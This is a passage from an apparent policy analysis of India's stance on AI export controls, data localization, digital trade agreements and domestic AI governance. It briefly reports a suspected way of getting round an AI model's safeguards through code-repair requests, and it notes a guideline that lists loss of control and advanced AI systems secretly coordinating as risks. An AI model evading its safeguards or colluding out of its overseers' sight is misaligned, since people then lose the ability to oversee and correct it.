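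Companies from 18 partners could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified how they would use them. The partners were ten EU countries, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The bureau would normally refuse sales to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls the first group Tier 1, the second Tier 3 and all other countries Tier 2. Tier 2 had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. India was one of them, along with Pakistan, Israel, Switzerland and 17 EU members.

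The bureau said it chose partners whose governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from being passed on to others, and whose companies would use AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. A country could in principle meet the first condition by improving its controls, but the second depended largely on whether the United States considered it a friend.

For Tier 2, the bureau measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

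TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. On that basis, a buyer in India would have had these routes:

- Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. These needed no licence and did not count against the national cap, but the buyer had to order directly and not through a distributor.
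- Ordinary licences, which the bureau would normally approve until the country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 combined. After that it would refuse.
- A higher national cap, up to double, if the Indian government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips.
- Approval as a "validated end user", which gave a data centre company its own allowance. It started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027.

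The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for validated companies did not count against the national cap. One approved Indian company could have owned several times as many chips as the cap allowed for the rest of the country. But it would have had to meet American standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains, and disclose business ties to the Chinese government or military. These conditions were less intrusive than the American guard on the Cray in New Delhi, but they applied to computers that Indian companies would own.

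The bureau deliberately kept Tier 2 behind the leaders. It set the allowances for validated companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. It wrote that ordinary licences would let these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Buyers in the partner countries also had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model, so an Indian company couldn't have got round the limit by training one in Japan.

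This is the closest the United States has come to the division India complained of in the NPT. Unlike the treaty's fixed cut-off date, the permitted level would have risen each year. If the bureau had kept the same policy after 2027, companies in Tier 2 could have kept improving their models but would have stayed about a year behind.

### The control on model weights

Under the rule, exporters would also need a licence for the unpublished weights of any AI model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The bureau would normally refuse licences for recipients outside the partner countries, because a single leak could put a model permanently in the wrong hands.

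Access again depended on the company's nationality. A Japanese or American company that met the security conditions could have stored such weights in a data centre in Mumbai, but an Indian company in the same building would normally have been refused them.

American jurisdiction also extended to models trained abroad. If an Indian company had used controlled American chips to train a closed model above the threshold, the model's weights would have come under US export law wherever they were. Sarvam's largest model was about 140 times too small to reach the threshold, but an Indian developer whose model met these conditions would have needed to check American rules before sending it to a foreign customer.

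The bureau deliberately left two large gaps in its control on model weights. First, it exempted models with published weights and closed models no more capable than the best published one. Second, it imposed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, because it wanted people worldwide to benefit from American AI without holding the weights. Most Indian users of ChatGPT or Claude would have noticed no change. Seventeen months later, Washington cut off that kind of online access.

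### What India could have bought

The chip rule's effect on India would have depended on who was buying. The table lists several purchases in H100 equivalents and compares them with the national cap of about 50,000. The rows for the IndiaAI Mission are approximate because its pool includes chips both weaker and stronger than the H100.

| Purchase | H100s or equivalent | Share of India's cap |
|---|---|---|
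| IndiaAI Mission's first round of H100s | 12,896 | 26% |
| The mission's pool in June 2026 | About 45,000 | 90% |
| The mission's hoped-for pool at the end of 2026 | About 100,000 | 200% |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | About 700,000 | 1,400% |

The last row is based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the power for the server, network and cooling. Reliance, the Indian conglomerate, has announced gigawatt-scale AI data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat.

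The mission could probably have got the chips it needed for most of this period. Private companies own its chips, and ten of them won contracts in the first round. If each had bought 1,700 H100s a year as small orders, they would have had 51,000 after three years without using any of the national cap. Some of the chips were already in India when the bureau began counting. Reaching the hoped-for 100,000 would have been harder and required either validated companies or government assurances.

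The rule could, however, have constrained Reliance's plans. Even with validated status and its full chip allowance for 2027, the company could have filled less than half of a one-gigawatt site. Few projects of that size would have been finished by then anyway, but investors decide on them years ahead, and the bureau had published no figures for 2028.

American cloud companies would have faced a different limit. Once validated, they could have built data centres around the world under a single approval, but with no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. Because 7 percent is still a lot for a company with millions of chips, the rule would have left plenty of room for American data centres in India. It would have made it harder for an Indian company to build a frontier-scale one.

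### Why Tier 2 stung

India, the United States, Japan and Australia form the Quad, a group that cooperates on security and technology in Asia, partly because of China. The rule put Japan and Australia in the top tier and India in the second, the same tier as Pakistan. India and the United States had been running a joint programme on critical technologies since 2023. In the same week that the rule came out, the United States eased older technology restrictions on India by removing three Indian nuclear institutions, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, from its list of restricted buyers.

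The cap was also unfair to populous countries. It was the same for every Tier 2 country, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, was allowed as many chips as Malta. The bureau had based the cap on what a country could train with the chips. That is a reasonable way to limit how many countries can build a frontier model, since the model is equally dangerous whatever the population of the country that trains it. It makes much less sense for hospitals, banks and schools, which need more chips as they serve more people.

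India was not singled out. Poland and Portugal, both treaty allies of the United States, were also in Tier 2. There was some reason for concern about diversion, since Bloomberg had reported in October 2024 that a Mumbai drug company was exporting servers built for advanced AI chips to Russia. The bureau did not cite that case or explain its decision on any individual country.

Indian reactions were worried rather than defiant. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* argued that the rule would concentrate AI capability in the top tier and steer the chip market towards places Washington preferred. A Tier 2 country would have to align with American export policy to get more computing power. IDSA also found the method behind the country caps unclear. Ashok Chandak, head of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little effect in 2025 but thought the largest planned data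 centres might face delays or have to shrink.

The government negotiated with the United States, and when Modi visited Washington in February 2025, he and President Donald Trump promised a joint plan for building American-made AI infrastructure in India and cooperation on access to processors. India had taken a similar approach in 2005, when it sought better terms for itself instead of a change in the rules for everyone. The bureau's rule allowed for this kind of bargain, since countries could earn a larger cap by giving assurances, but the bureau's list of such countries, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), was empty.

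### What replaced the rule

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries that had been downgraded to "second-tier status". It told its officials not to enforce the new requirements and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

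The formal repeal was slower. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the federal code still contained the special exception for partner countries in August 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes official guidance from June 2026 on which requirements still applied. An older requirement, from 2023, covers companies whose parent is in China or another embargoed country, even if they operate elsewhere. An Indian company faces no national cap, but the Indian branch of a Chinese company may still need a licence.

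Washington made separate deals in place of published tiers. In May 2025 it agreed to large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though both had been in Tier 2. It then eased its policy on China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began case-by-case review of applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200. A year earlier, the bureau had planned to ration chips of this class to India because some might be diverted to China.

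India gained from the repeal, but there is little sign that India caused it. The repeal freed about 120 countries from the rule at the same time. Chip and cloud companies had lobbied hard against it, and the new president preferred to bargain with governments one at a time. That approach suited India, which has a bigger market to offer than most of the other countries.

### The order of June 2026

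On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about its two newest models, the publicly available Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic could not give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

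The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The order therefore applied to an Indian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Bengaluru, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence that this was happening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic guessed that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company had seen a demonstration,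 which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

The legal basis was unusual. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the government tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The notice relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, which does not include India. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of such powers over an AI model already on sale. An official later told Congress that no other department had reviewed the decision and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

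Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so Indian companies lost the best tools for a while but could still use AI.

The order therefore made no distinction between foreign countries, unlike the chip rule, which had put Britain and Japan in its top tier in 2025. Even staff at the British government's AI institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, were barred unless they were American. India could fairly complain that Washington had ignored its interests, but not that it had singled India out.

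### India's response and the American assurance

The Indian government began work on a plan within days. According to Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, it asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and wanted domestically controlled infrastructure to soften the effect of future restrictions. The plan might expand the IndiaAI Mission or create a new programme, with more data centres in India.

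More data centres would not have helped much that June. Indian users lost Fable because an American company controlled it, and a data centre in Chennai could not have run a model that nobody in India had. It could have run an Indian model or a downloaded one, but in 2026 those were weaker. The plan makes more sense as insurance against a longer ban, which would give Indian developers time to improve the models they had.

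India also took the matter up with Washington. In late June S. Krishnan of the IT ministry led the Indian delegation to a meeting there and raised the danger of an AI "kill switch". By his account, reported by Seth (2026) in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, the US answered that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off".

Those first four words limit the assurance to technology that India already has, so it does not oblige the United States to provide the next model. Krishnan added that the Americans were thinking about reviewing models internally before their release. If they do, they could restrict a future model at that stage, before India had any access to lose. He also described the promise tentatively, calling it an understanding and saying "I think" it was an assurance.

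Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These organisations were American (Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). The company was still working with the US government on who else should get Mythos.

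Anthropic did most of the visible bargaining. Lutnick's second letter credited it with "significant progress" and mentioned its promise to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also attributes the reversal to Anthropic's security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration. Krishnan spoke only days before the controls ended, so India's complaint may have added a little pressure, but nothing in the terms reflects it.

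### Pax Silica and the Chinese alternative

Krishnan was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group that aims to build supply chains for AI without China. The United States launched the group in December 2025 without India, which caused some embarrassment in New Delhi. India joined in February 2026. Israel and Singapore had been in Tier 2 a year before the launch but took part from the start, so a country's standing in Washington's technology policy can evidently change quite fast.

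Membership did not protect India from the June order, which came only four months after it joined. But it gave India a meeting where it could complain to the right officials within two weeks, which it lacked when it fell out with its nuclear suppliers in the 1970s. Membership also makes it more awkward for India to turn to Chinese technology when the American supply fails, because the group is organised against dependence on China.

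India cannot count on Chinese models as a fallback either, even though companies such as DeepSeek publish their weights and Sarvam already hosts several of them. There were reports in 2026 that China planned limits on its own models, and Beijing has used export licences against India's interests before. In April 2025 it restricted sales of rare-earth magnets, and Indian carmakers soon ran short. Weights that Indians have already downloaded would keep working, but if Beijing banned the publication of new ones, the Chinese models India already has would fall further behind every month.

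### A ranked order or a negotiable one

The two American measures partly support those Indians who see a hierarchy in AI. In 2025, the United States set out which countries could reach the frontier and which had to stay a year behind it. In 2026, it gave its own citizens priority over everyone else, then restored access to American organisations first. It abandoned both policies but kept the powers it had used, so it could bring back either one without a vote in Congress, and India would have no formal say.

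Others will see a record of accommodation, because India went from Tier 2 to no cap in four months, from outside Pax Silica to inside it in about two months, and from a ban on Fable to full access in 19 days. On this record, Raja Mohan's advice to stay close to Washington looks better than a policy of protest.

The second reading is hard to support because India clearly won only one of these reversals, its place in Pax Silica. The chip rule ended for about 120 countries at once, and the order on Fable ended for the whole world. Stronger evidence of India's bargaining power would be a restriction that exempted India but not, say, Brazil or Indonesia, as the 2008 nuclear waiver exempted India but not Pakistan. No American measure on AI has done that so far. The promise Krishnan reported might be such an exemption, but only if it holds the next time Washington cuts off foreign access.

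The evidence suggests that access to AI does depend on a country's rank, but that ranks can change quickly. For India, this instability may be a more serious problem than the rank itself. India knew its status under the NPT and could plan a fifty-year programme around it, whereas an Indian bank choosing an AI model in 2026 did not know whether it would still have that model in a month.

A treaty could give India some certainty that a verbal promise does not, since a commerce secretary could not change it with a single letter. It might also bind the United States, which none of these controls did. India's complaints in June were about losing a product it used, and Krishnan asked Washington to keep supplying it. He was not objecting to limits on how powerful such models may become. An Indian government could resent the order and, without contradicting itself, sign an agreement that capped American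 and Indian models alike.

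## Is refusal a principle or a bargaining position? India's record on data and digital trade

Since 2019 other governments have offered India several agreements on data and digital trade. India could choose whether to join these agreements, so they are better evidence of how it treats voluntary rules than export controls are. Unlike the NPT, none of them sorted countries into permanent classes. India refused the agreements that large groups of countries negotiated, then accepted many of the same rules in a deal with Britain. At home it dropped most of its demands that companies keep data in India, but it has so far avoided promising other governments that it won't bring them back.

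### The Osaka refusal

The Osaka Track, launched at the G20 summit in Japan in June 2019, is a process for making rules on cross-border data flows and online trade. It grew out of "data free flow with trust", a proposal by the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, to remove restrictions on moving data between countries. India, Indonesia and South Africa were among the countries that declined to join, according to Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy*.

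Joining would have committed India to very little. In Global Affairs Canada's *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019), 23 countries and the EU promise to hold "international policy discussions" and to seek "a high standard agreement with the participation of as many WTO Members as possible". They hoped for substantial progress by June 2020. The text does not require anyone to let data leave the country, and China and Russia both signed despite their strict data laws. India even endorsed the summit's main declaration, which included favourable language on data free flow with trust.

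India refused to sign because of what the talks might lead to. It described data as a "new form of wealth" and said that the needs of developing countries had to count, according to Scroll.in's *G20 summit*. Takshashila Institution's *What does refusal to sign the Osaka Track mean for India?* explains this as a wish to keep as much data as possible inside the country, as one would with actual wealth. The comparison is weak, because India still has its data after a company copies it abroad. India loses something if foreign companies earn most of the profit from Indians' data, but storing the data in India doesn't change who earns it.

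The government also wanted "policy space", meaning freedom to set its own policy before accepting international rules. This reason was stronger in 2019, when India had a draft data protection bill but no law. According to Mondaq, India also objected to negotiating on data within a smaller group and wanted to use the World Trade Organization's 1998 work programme on e-commerce, where all members take part and decide by consensus.

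Palit (2019) argued that by staying away India was losing the chance to shape digital trade rules to its benefit, much as Raja Mohan later argued about AI. The other countries finished a text without India in 2024, but it contains no binding rules on data flows or localization, largely because the United States had withdrawn its support for them the year before. India therefore avoided the rules it had feared, although it lost influence by staying out.

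### What had to stay in India

Data localization laws require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. India's broadest such rule applies to payments. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank, India's central bank, gave payment companies six months to store their Indian payment data only in India, so that the bank would have "unfettered access" for supervision. American companies including Visa, Mastercard and Google lobbied against such rules. In 2021 the bank barred Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from taking on new Indian customers for not complying, and it lifted the last of these bans in August 2022.

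The general rules for personal data became looser with almost every draft.

| Measure | What had to stay in India | What could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank order, 2018 | All payment data | A copy of the foreign part of a cross-border payment; companies could also process payments abroad if they deleted the data there within a day |
| Draft bill, 2018 | A copy of almost all personal data, and all "critical" data | Copies of non-critical data, under conditions |
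| Bill, 2019 | A copy of sensitive data, such as health and financial records, and all critical data | Ordinary personal data; copies of sensitive data under conditions |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Nothing by default | All personal data, except to countries the government names |
| Rules under the Act, 2025 | Any personal data the government specifies, if a designated large company holds it | Everything else, subject to orders about giving data to foreign governments |

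Neither bill defined critical data, so the government could decide what counted. The government withdrew the 2019 bill in August 2022, after a parliamentary committee proposed 81 amendments. A new draft that November would have allowed transfers only to countries on an approved list. The 2023 Act reversed this and allows transfers to any country unless the government restricts them.

The Act left stricter rules for particular industries in place, including the Reserve Bank's order and an older requirement to keep insurance records in India. The 2025 Rules then brought back part of what the Act had dropped by allowing the government, on a committee's advice, to name types of personal data that a "significant data fiduciary" may not send abroad. The government gives companies this designation for reasons such as the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold. As issued, the Rules gave companies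 18 months, until May 2027, to comply with most duties.

Companies can now move most data freely, but the Indian government can stop them without going back to parliament, much as the US government can bring back its AI export controls.

### Costs and benefits of localization

The expert committee behind the 2018 bill, led by the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna, expected localization to help law enforcement, reduce India's reliance on undersea cables, limit foreign surveillance and support an Indian AI industry.

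Access for regulators is the most convincing benefit. The Reserve Bank can inspect records in Mumbai without asking another government for help, and it was able to punish companies that kept them elsewhere. The protection from surveillance is much weaker, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and American cloud providers hold much of India's data.

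The argument about AI has a gap too, because data that Google stores in India still belongs to Google or its customers, and Sarvam can't train a model on it. In 2020, a second government committee proposed requiring companies to share some non-personal data, which would have filled the gap, but the government did not adopt the proposal.

India's data centre capacity has grown more than fourfold since 2020, and supporters of localization can point to the payments rule as one cause. But most of that growth came while the government was abandoning its general localization requirement, and demand for cloud services was rising anyway. The recent tax breaks for foreign cloud companies also suggest that the government thinks incentives are enough to attract data centres.

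The costs of localization are hard to measure. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, estimated in 2014 that localization across the whole economy would reduce India's GDP by 0.8 percent, and that the narrower rules then proposed or in force would reduce it by 0.1 percent. These figures come from a model and predate all the measures in the table, so they are only a rough guide, but the difference between them is plausible. A rule for payments mostly affects a few large companies that can afford local servers, while a rule for all personal data also affects a small Indian firm that uses foreign accounting software. Card companies also say localization makes fraud harder to detect, because they look for patterns across many countries.

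### Keeping other countries' agreements out of the WTO

India stayed out of the digital trade talks and also tried to stop the participating countries from making the resulting Agreement on Electronic Commerce part of WTO law. A "plurilateral" agreement binds only the members that join it, but adding one to the WTO's rules requires the consent of every WTO member. By July 2026 the agreement had 67 participants, about 40 percent of the WTO's membership, and was still blocked.

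The participants had decided to go ahead with interim arrangements. India objected to their plan to use WTO staff and have the director-general hold the ratification documents, and it questioned the proposed committee. It asked for "the institutional basis" for these arrangements when members had not agreed to them (Trade β Blog, *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status*, 2026). Pakistan raised similar concerns but said it had no problem with the agreement's content. The United States and Brazil also had doubts about the agreement's status. In October the United States criticised the director-general for accepting the role, and the EU defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

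Countries with quite different interests therefore support India's point about procedure. It is still odd for India to block an agreement that would not bind it, since it did not try to block the NPT.

India answers that these deals also affect countries that stay out. It said in a September 2026 submission, quoted in *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (The Indian Express, 2026), that staying out "should not prejudice the rights or interests of non-participating members". India also feared that new deals would divert money and attention from developing countries' concerns. One of its own concerns is its public food stocks programme, which several developed countries say distorts trade.

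The WTO's consensus rule gives India leverage on such issues, and India has used it before. In July 2014 it blocked an agreement on customs procedures that it had accepted in principle the previous December, because it wanted firmer protection for its food stocks. India got an assurance that November, let the agreement through and ratified it in 2016. It would lose this leverage if groups of members could add agreements without its consent.

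The claim that India is resisting rules made by a few is also hard to apply to the Investment Facilitation for Development agreement, which China backs. About 130 of the WTO's 166 members support it, including 94 developing economies. India was the main holdout when it blocked the agreement at the ministerial conference in March 2026, and Gambia and Costa Rica later asked India to give way.

In September, after hosting the BRICS summit and holding talks with China, India circulated principles for safeguards under which the WTO might accept plurilateral agreements. It had repeated its hard line against such agreements as recently as December 2025. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has really changed its position or is trying to look more conciliatory. The principles do not specify the safeguards, and members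 may take years to negotiate them, so India has not yet conceded anything.

### Customs duties on downloads

Since 1998 WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. They renewed this moratorium at successive conferences, though India repeatedly opposed it. Developing countries argued that it cost them revenue and limited their options as trade moved online, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WTO MC14 Ends Without Deal as E-Commerce Moratorium Lapses*.

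Business Standard's *WTO talks conclude, no consensus on extension of ecommerce duty moratorium* cites an estimate that India could be losing more than $500 million a year under the moratorium. That is roughly 2 percent of its customs revenue. The real loss is probably smaller, since people buy less when a tax raises prices. India also sells far more software and computer services abroad than it buys, so it could lose more than it gained if other countries started taxing digital imports.

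The moratorium lapsed after the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Nandi (2026), in *WTO's MC14 concludes without declaration as countries 'ran out of time'*, says that India and Brazil refused to give in to American pressure for a permanent or long-term ban. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) gives India a smaller part in the outcome. It reports that India at first opposed any extension but later signalled that it could compromise, and that the final deadlock was between the United States, which wanted a long extension, and Brazil, which would accept about two years. McLoone (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, reports that the moratorium was still lapsed in October.

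India got the result it had long asked for, but it had been willing to settle for less.

### What India promised Britain

Before 2025, only two of India's trade agreements, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had a chapter on digital trade, and each was either narrow or non-binding (Jain, in *India-UK Trade Deal Sets a New Benchmark for India’s Digital Trade*). India and Britain signed their Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement in July 2025, and it came into force a year later. Mukherjee (2025), in *India-UK CETA*, notes that India made firm commitments in this agreement, whereas it had promised the Emirates only that it "shall endeavour" to act.

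Trade Notes' *India-UK CETA*, by a former legal adviser to Australia's trade negotiators, calls the digital chapter the most ambitious that India has agreed to. The chapter covers much the same ground as the WTO e-commerce agreement that India was blocking, but it goes further on source code. Neither country may demand "the transfer of, or access to, the source code" of software from the other as a condition of doing business, according to a minister's reply to parliament reported in Rediff's *India-UK Trade Pact*. The exceptions for specific cases could matter for AI, because a regulator may want to look inside a foreign product before allowing it into a hospital or a bank.

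India held out on other points. The chapter does not ban customs duties on electronic transmissions and does not require either country to let data flow freely or give up localization. Instead, a review clause, Article 12.20, lets Britain require talks on adding rules on data flows, localization or personal data protection if India later accepts such rules in another trade agreement.

The two governments describe the review differently. The minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in December 2025 that it would keep the agreement in line with India's changing data rules. In *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* (2025), the British government says it can negotiate on data "when they [India] agree similar commitments" with other partners. The British version is closer to how the article works, though "when" implies that India will eventually agree to such rules with someone. The clause does not force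 India to accept them, but it gives India more reason not to concede them to anyone else, since Britain will ask for the same.

### The talks with the United States

The United States has pressed for more. In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (February 2026), both countries promise to deal with "discriminatory or burdensome practices" that hold back online commerce, and to work towards ambitious rules on it in a later, full trade agreement. The sentence on digital trade doesn't mention data flows or localization, and it leaves the two governments to decide which practices are burdensome.

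An American fact sheet published a few days later claimed more, saying that India would remove its digital services taxes and negotiate rules banning duties on electronic transmissions (TaxTMI reproduces the passage). Washington soon dropped the tax commitment from the fact sheet, according to India Briefing's *After 10 Months of Tariff Deadlock, US and India Find Common Ground* (2026). A senior Indian source said that digital trade was not part of the interim deal and would come later (Surabhi, *India-US trade deal*, 2026).

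India had already abolished the two taxes, a 6 percent levy on online advertising and a 2 percent tax on foreign e-commerce companies (Financial Express, *India to scrap digital tax, ease online trade rules*, 2026). Confirming this in a trade deal would have cost India no revenue, but India would have given up the freedom to bring the taxes back. It has also kept this kind of freedom over nuclear tests.

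Later in the year India was weighing concessions on data governance and access to its digital market but had made no final decision, according to Outlook Business. The talks covered data flows and localization. By November officials said the first part of the agreement was nearly finished, but it would not cover services (Mishra, in *US assures India of comparative advantage under trade deal*). Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026) reports that the two governments were discussing those three subjects outside the formal negotiations. The agreement could not be signed until Washington had settled its new tariffs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trade Deal With US Hinges On New Tariff Framework Says Rajesh Agrawal*.

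The February statement also promises more trade in GPUs and cooperation on export controls. India is therefore discussing its digital rules with the same government that decides which AI chips India can buy, so it has a reason to be flexible on those rules to get more chips.

### How firm the refusals are

India wrote digital rules with Britain alone, so it can hardly object on principle to all rules made by small groups. Its principle seems to be that countries may make whatever deals they like among themselves but may not turn them into WTO rules without every member's consent. India has defended that position for years, even though doing so has somewhat hurt its reputation among developing countries, so the position is more than a pretext. Even so, by September 2026 India was discussing the terms on which it might give way.

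The desire to protect domestic firms explains some of the record. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, the head of Reliance, campaigned against "data colonisation" by global corporations, and his company has since invested heavily in data centres. But Indian firms disagreed about localization. The software industry's association opposed broad localization because its members process foreigners' data and would suffer if other countries copied the rule. The payments order did not keep foreign companies out of the market either. In 2025 Google Pay and Walmart-controlled PhonePe handled about four-fifths of the transactions on UPI, India's instant payment system. If the government's main aim was to protect Indian companies, localization was a poor way to do it, and the government later dropped most of the policy.

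The evidence better fits a pattern in which India refuses and then negotiates its entry, as it did with the nuclear trade rules. India blocked the customs agreement and joined once it had an assurance on food. It stayed out of the e-commerce talks, then gave Britain most of the same commitments in return for access to the British market. But seven years after the Osaka Track was launched, India still has not joined it, and as of November 2026 it had not promised Britain or the United States that data may leave the country freely. It has held out longest against rules that would stop a future government from changing policy, even where its present law already allows what other countries want.

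The Osaka refusal also bears on whether India mainly objects to limits that others set without it. India could have helped to write the rules in 2019 and chose not to, so the chance to take part was not enough to win its agreement. In the later cases, India changed its position because it got something specific in return.

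## Does India oppose AI regulation or only rules made abroad? Its domestic choices

India stayed out of digital trade agreements, which kept it free to write its own rules for technology. It has used that freedom to make platforms label deepfakes and companies report cyberattacks within hours, but it has never limited how powerful an AI model may be. Its only attempt to control models before their release lasted two weeks.

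### The permission rule of March 2024

In April 2023 the IT ministry told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. On 1 March 2024 it sent online platforms an advisory that was stricter than any AI rule then in force in Europe or the United States. It required platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to warn users that such a model's answers might be wrong, make sure their AI did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections, and report back within 15 days.

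A general election was weeks away, and officials had just objected to the answer Google's chatbot Gemini gave when asked whether Modi was a fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said the answer broke Indian law.

The advisory did not define an unreliable model or give criteria for permission. All large language models make mistakes, so the advisory could have covered every one of them. Startup founders and investors protested, and within three days Chandrasekhar said the rule was for large platforms, not startups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the warnings but dropped the requirements to get permission and submit a report.

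The advisory's legal basis was weak too. The ministry presented it as an application of the Information Technology Act of 2000, which does not clearly let the ministry license AI models. But a platform that ignored the advisory risked losing the Act's protection from liability for what its users post.

This episode suggests that Indian officials don't reject advance controls on principle. In 2024 they wanted to require permission for foreign models to enter India, two years before Washington required permission to export Anthropic's models. But they worried much more about what a chatbot might say than about what it might help someone do. They also gave in to Indian startups almost immediately, and those startups would probably oppose an international limit that affected them.

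### How the 2025 Guidelines work

The ministry next tried a much lighter approach. In July 2025 it appointed a committee, whose work the Government of India published that November as the India AI Governance Guidelines. They are recommendations and have no legal force. The committee adapted their seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank report on AI in finance:

1. trust
2. people first
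3. innovation over restraint
4. fairness and equity
5. accountability
6. systems that users and regulators can understand
7. safety, resilience and sustainability

The third principle gives priority to responsible innovation over "cautionary restraint", but only when all other things are equal. An official PIB explainer omits that condition and says that the Guidelines put innovation over restraint. The condition matters because other things would not be equal if a model were seriously dangerous.

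The committee's decision to regulate the uses of AI rather than "the underlying technology itself" matters more for international limits. Under this approach, the Reserve Bank would supervise a bank's lending model, for example, but nobody would supervise the general model it is built on. This works well for unfair loans but less well for a model that can help someone attack a power grid, because that danger exists before any regulated business uses the model.

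The committee thought existing laws covered many of the risks. For instance, the criminal code and the Information Technology Act apply to someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person. The committee also found gaps in the law. AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, which Indian law forbids clinics to disclose because some families have used the information to abort girls. The law is also unclear about who is liable for AI output, because it protects platforms from liability for other people's content, and a chatbot generates its own. The committee recommended amending particular laws and said a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage".

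The Guidelines address extreme risks. They list loss of control among six categories of risk and describe how advanced AI systems might secretly coordinate with each other. They recommend requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure, and suggest automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for a person to intervene, as in high-speed trading.

Most of the other safeguards are voluntary, though regulators may make some of them compulsory as the industry matures. The chapters on regulation, risk and accountability set no compute threshold, require no test before a model's release and place no special duties on frontier developers. The same recommendations would apply to Sarvam and to a company that trained a model a hundred times larger.

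The Guidelines divide oversight among several bodies. An AI Governance Group coordinates policy across ministries, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The IndiaAI Safety Institute does research, drafts standards and tests systems. Enforcement stays with existing regulators such as the Reserve Bank.

The government has since set up the coordinating group, called AIGEG, without those regulators, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. One of the group's tasks is to sort uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot or defer. The "defer" category shows that officials can imagine holding back some uses of AI, but the excluded regulators would have to enforce any such decision.

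### Compliance by design

India's other main idea is "techno-legal" regulation, building legal requirements into the technology so that users can hardly avoid complying. The Guidelines cite UPI, the payment system, and Aadhaar, the national identity system, as ways to reach very large numbers of people with privacy and auditing built in.

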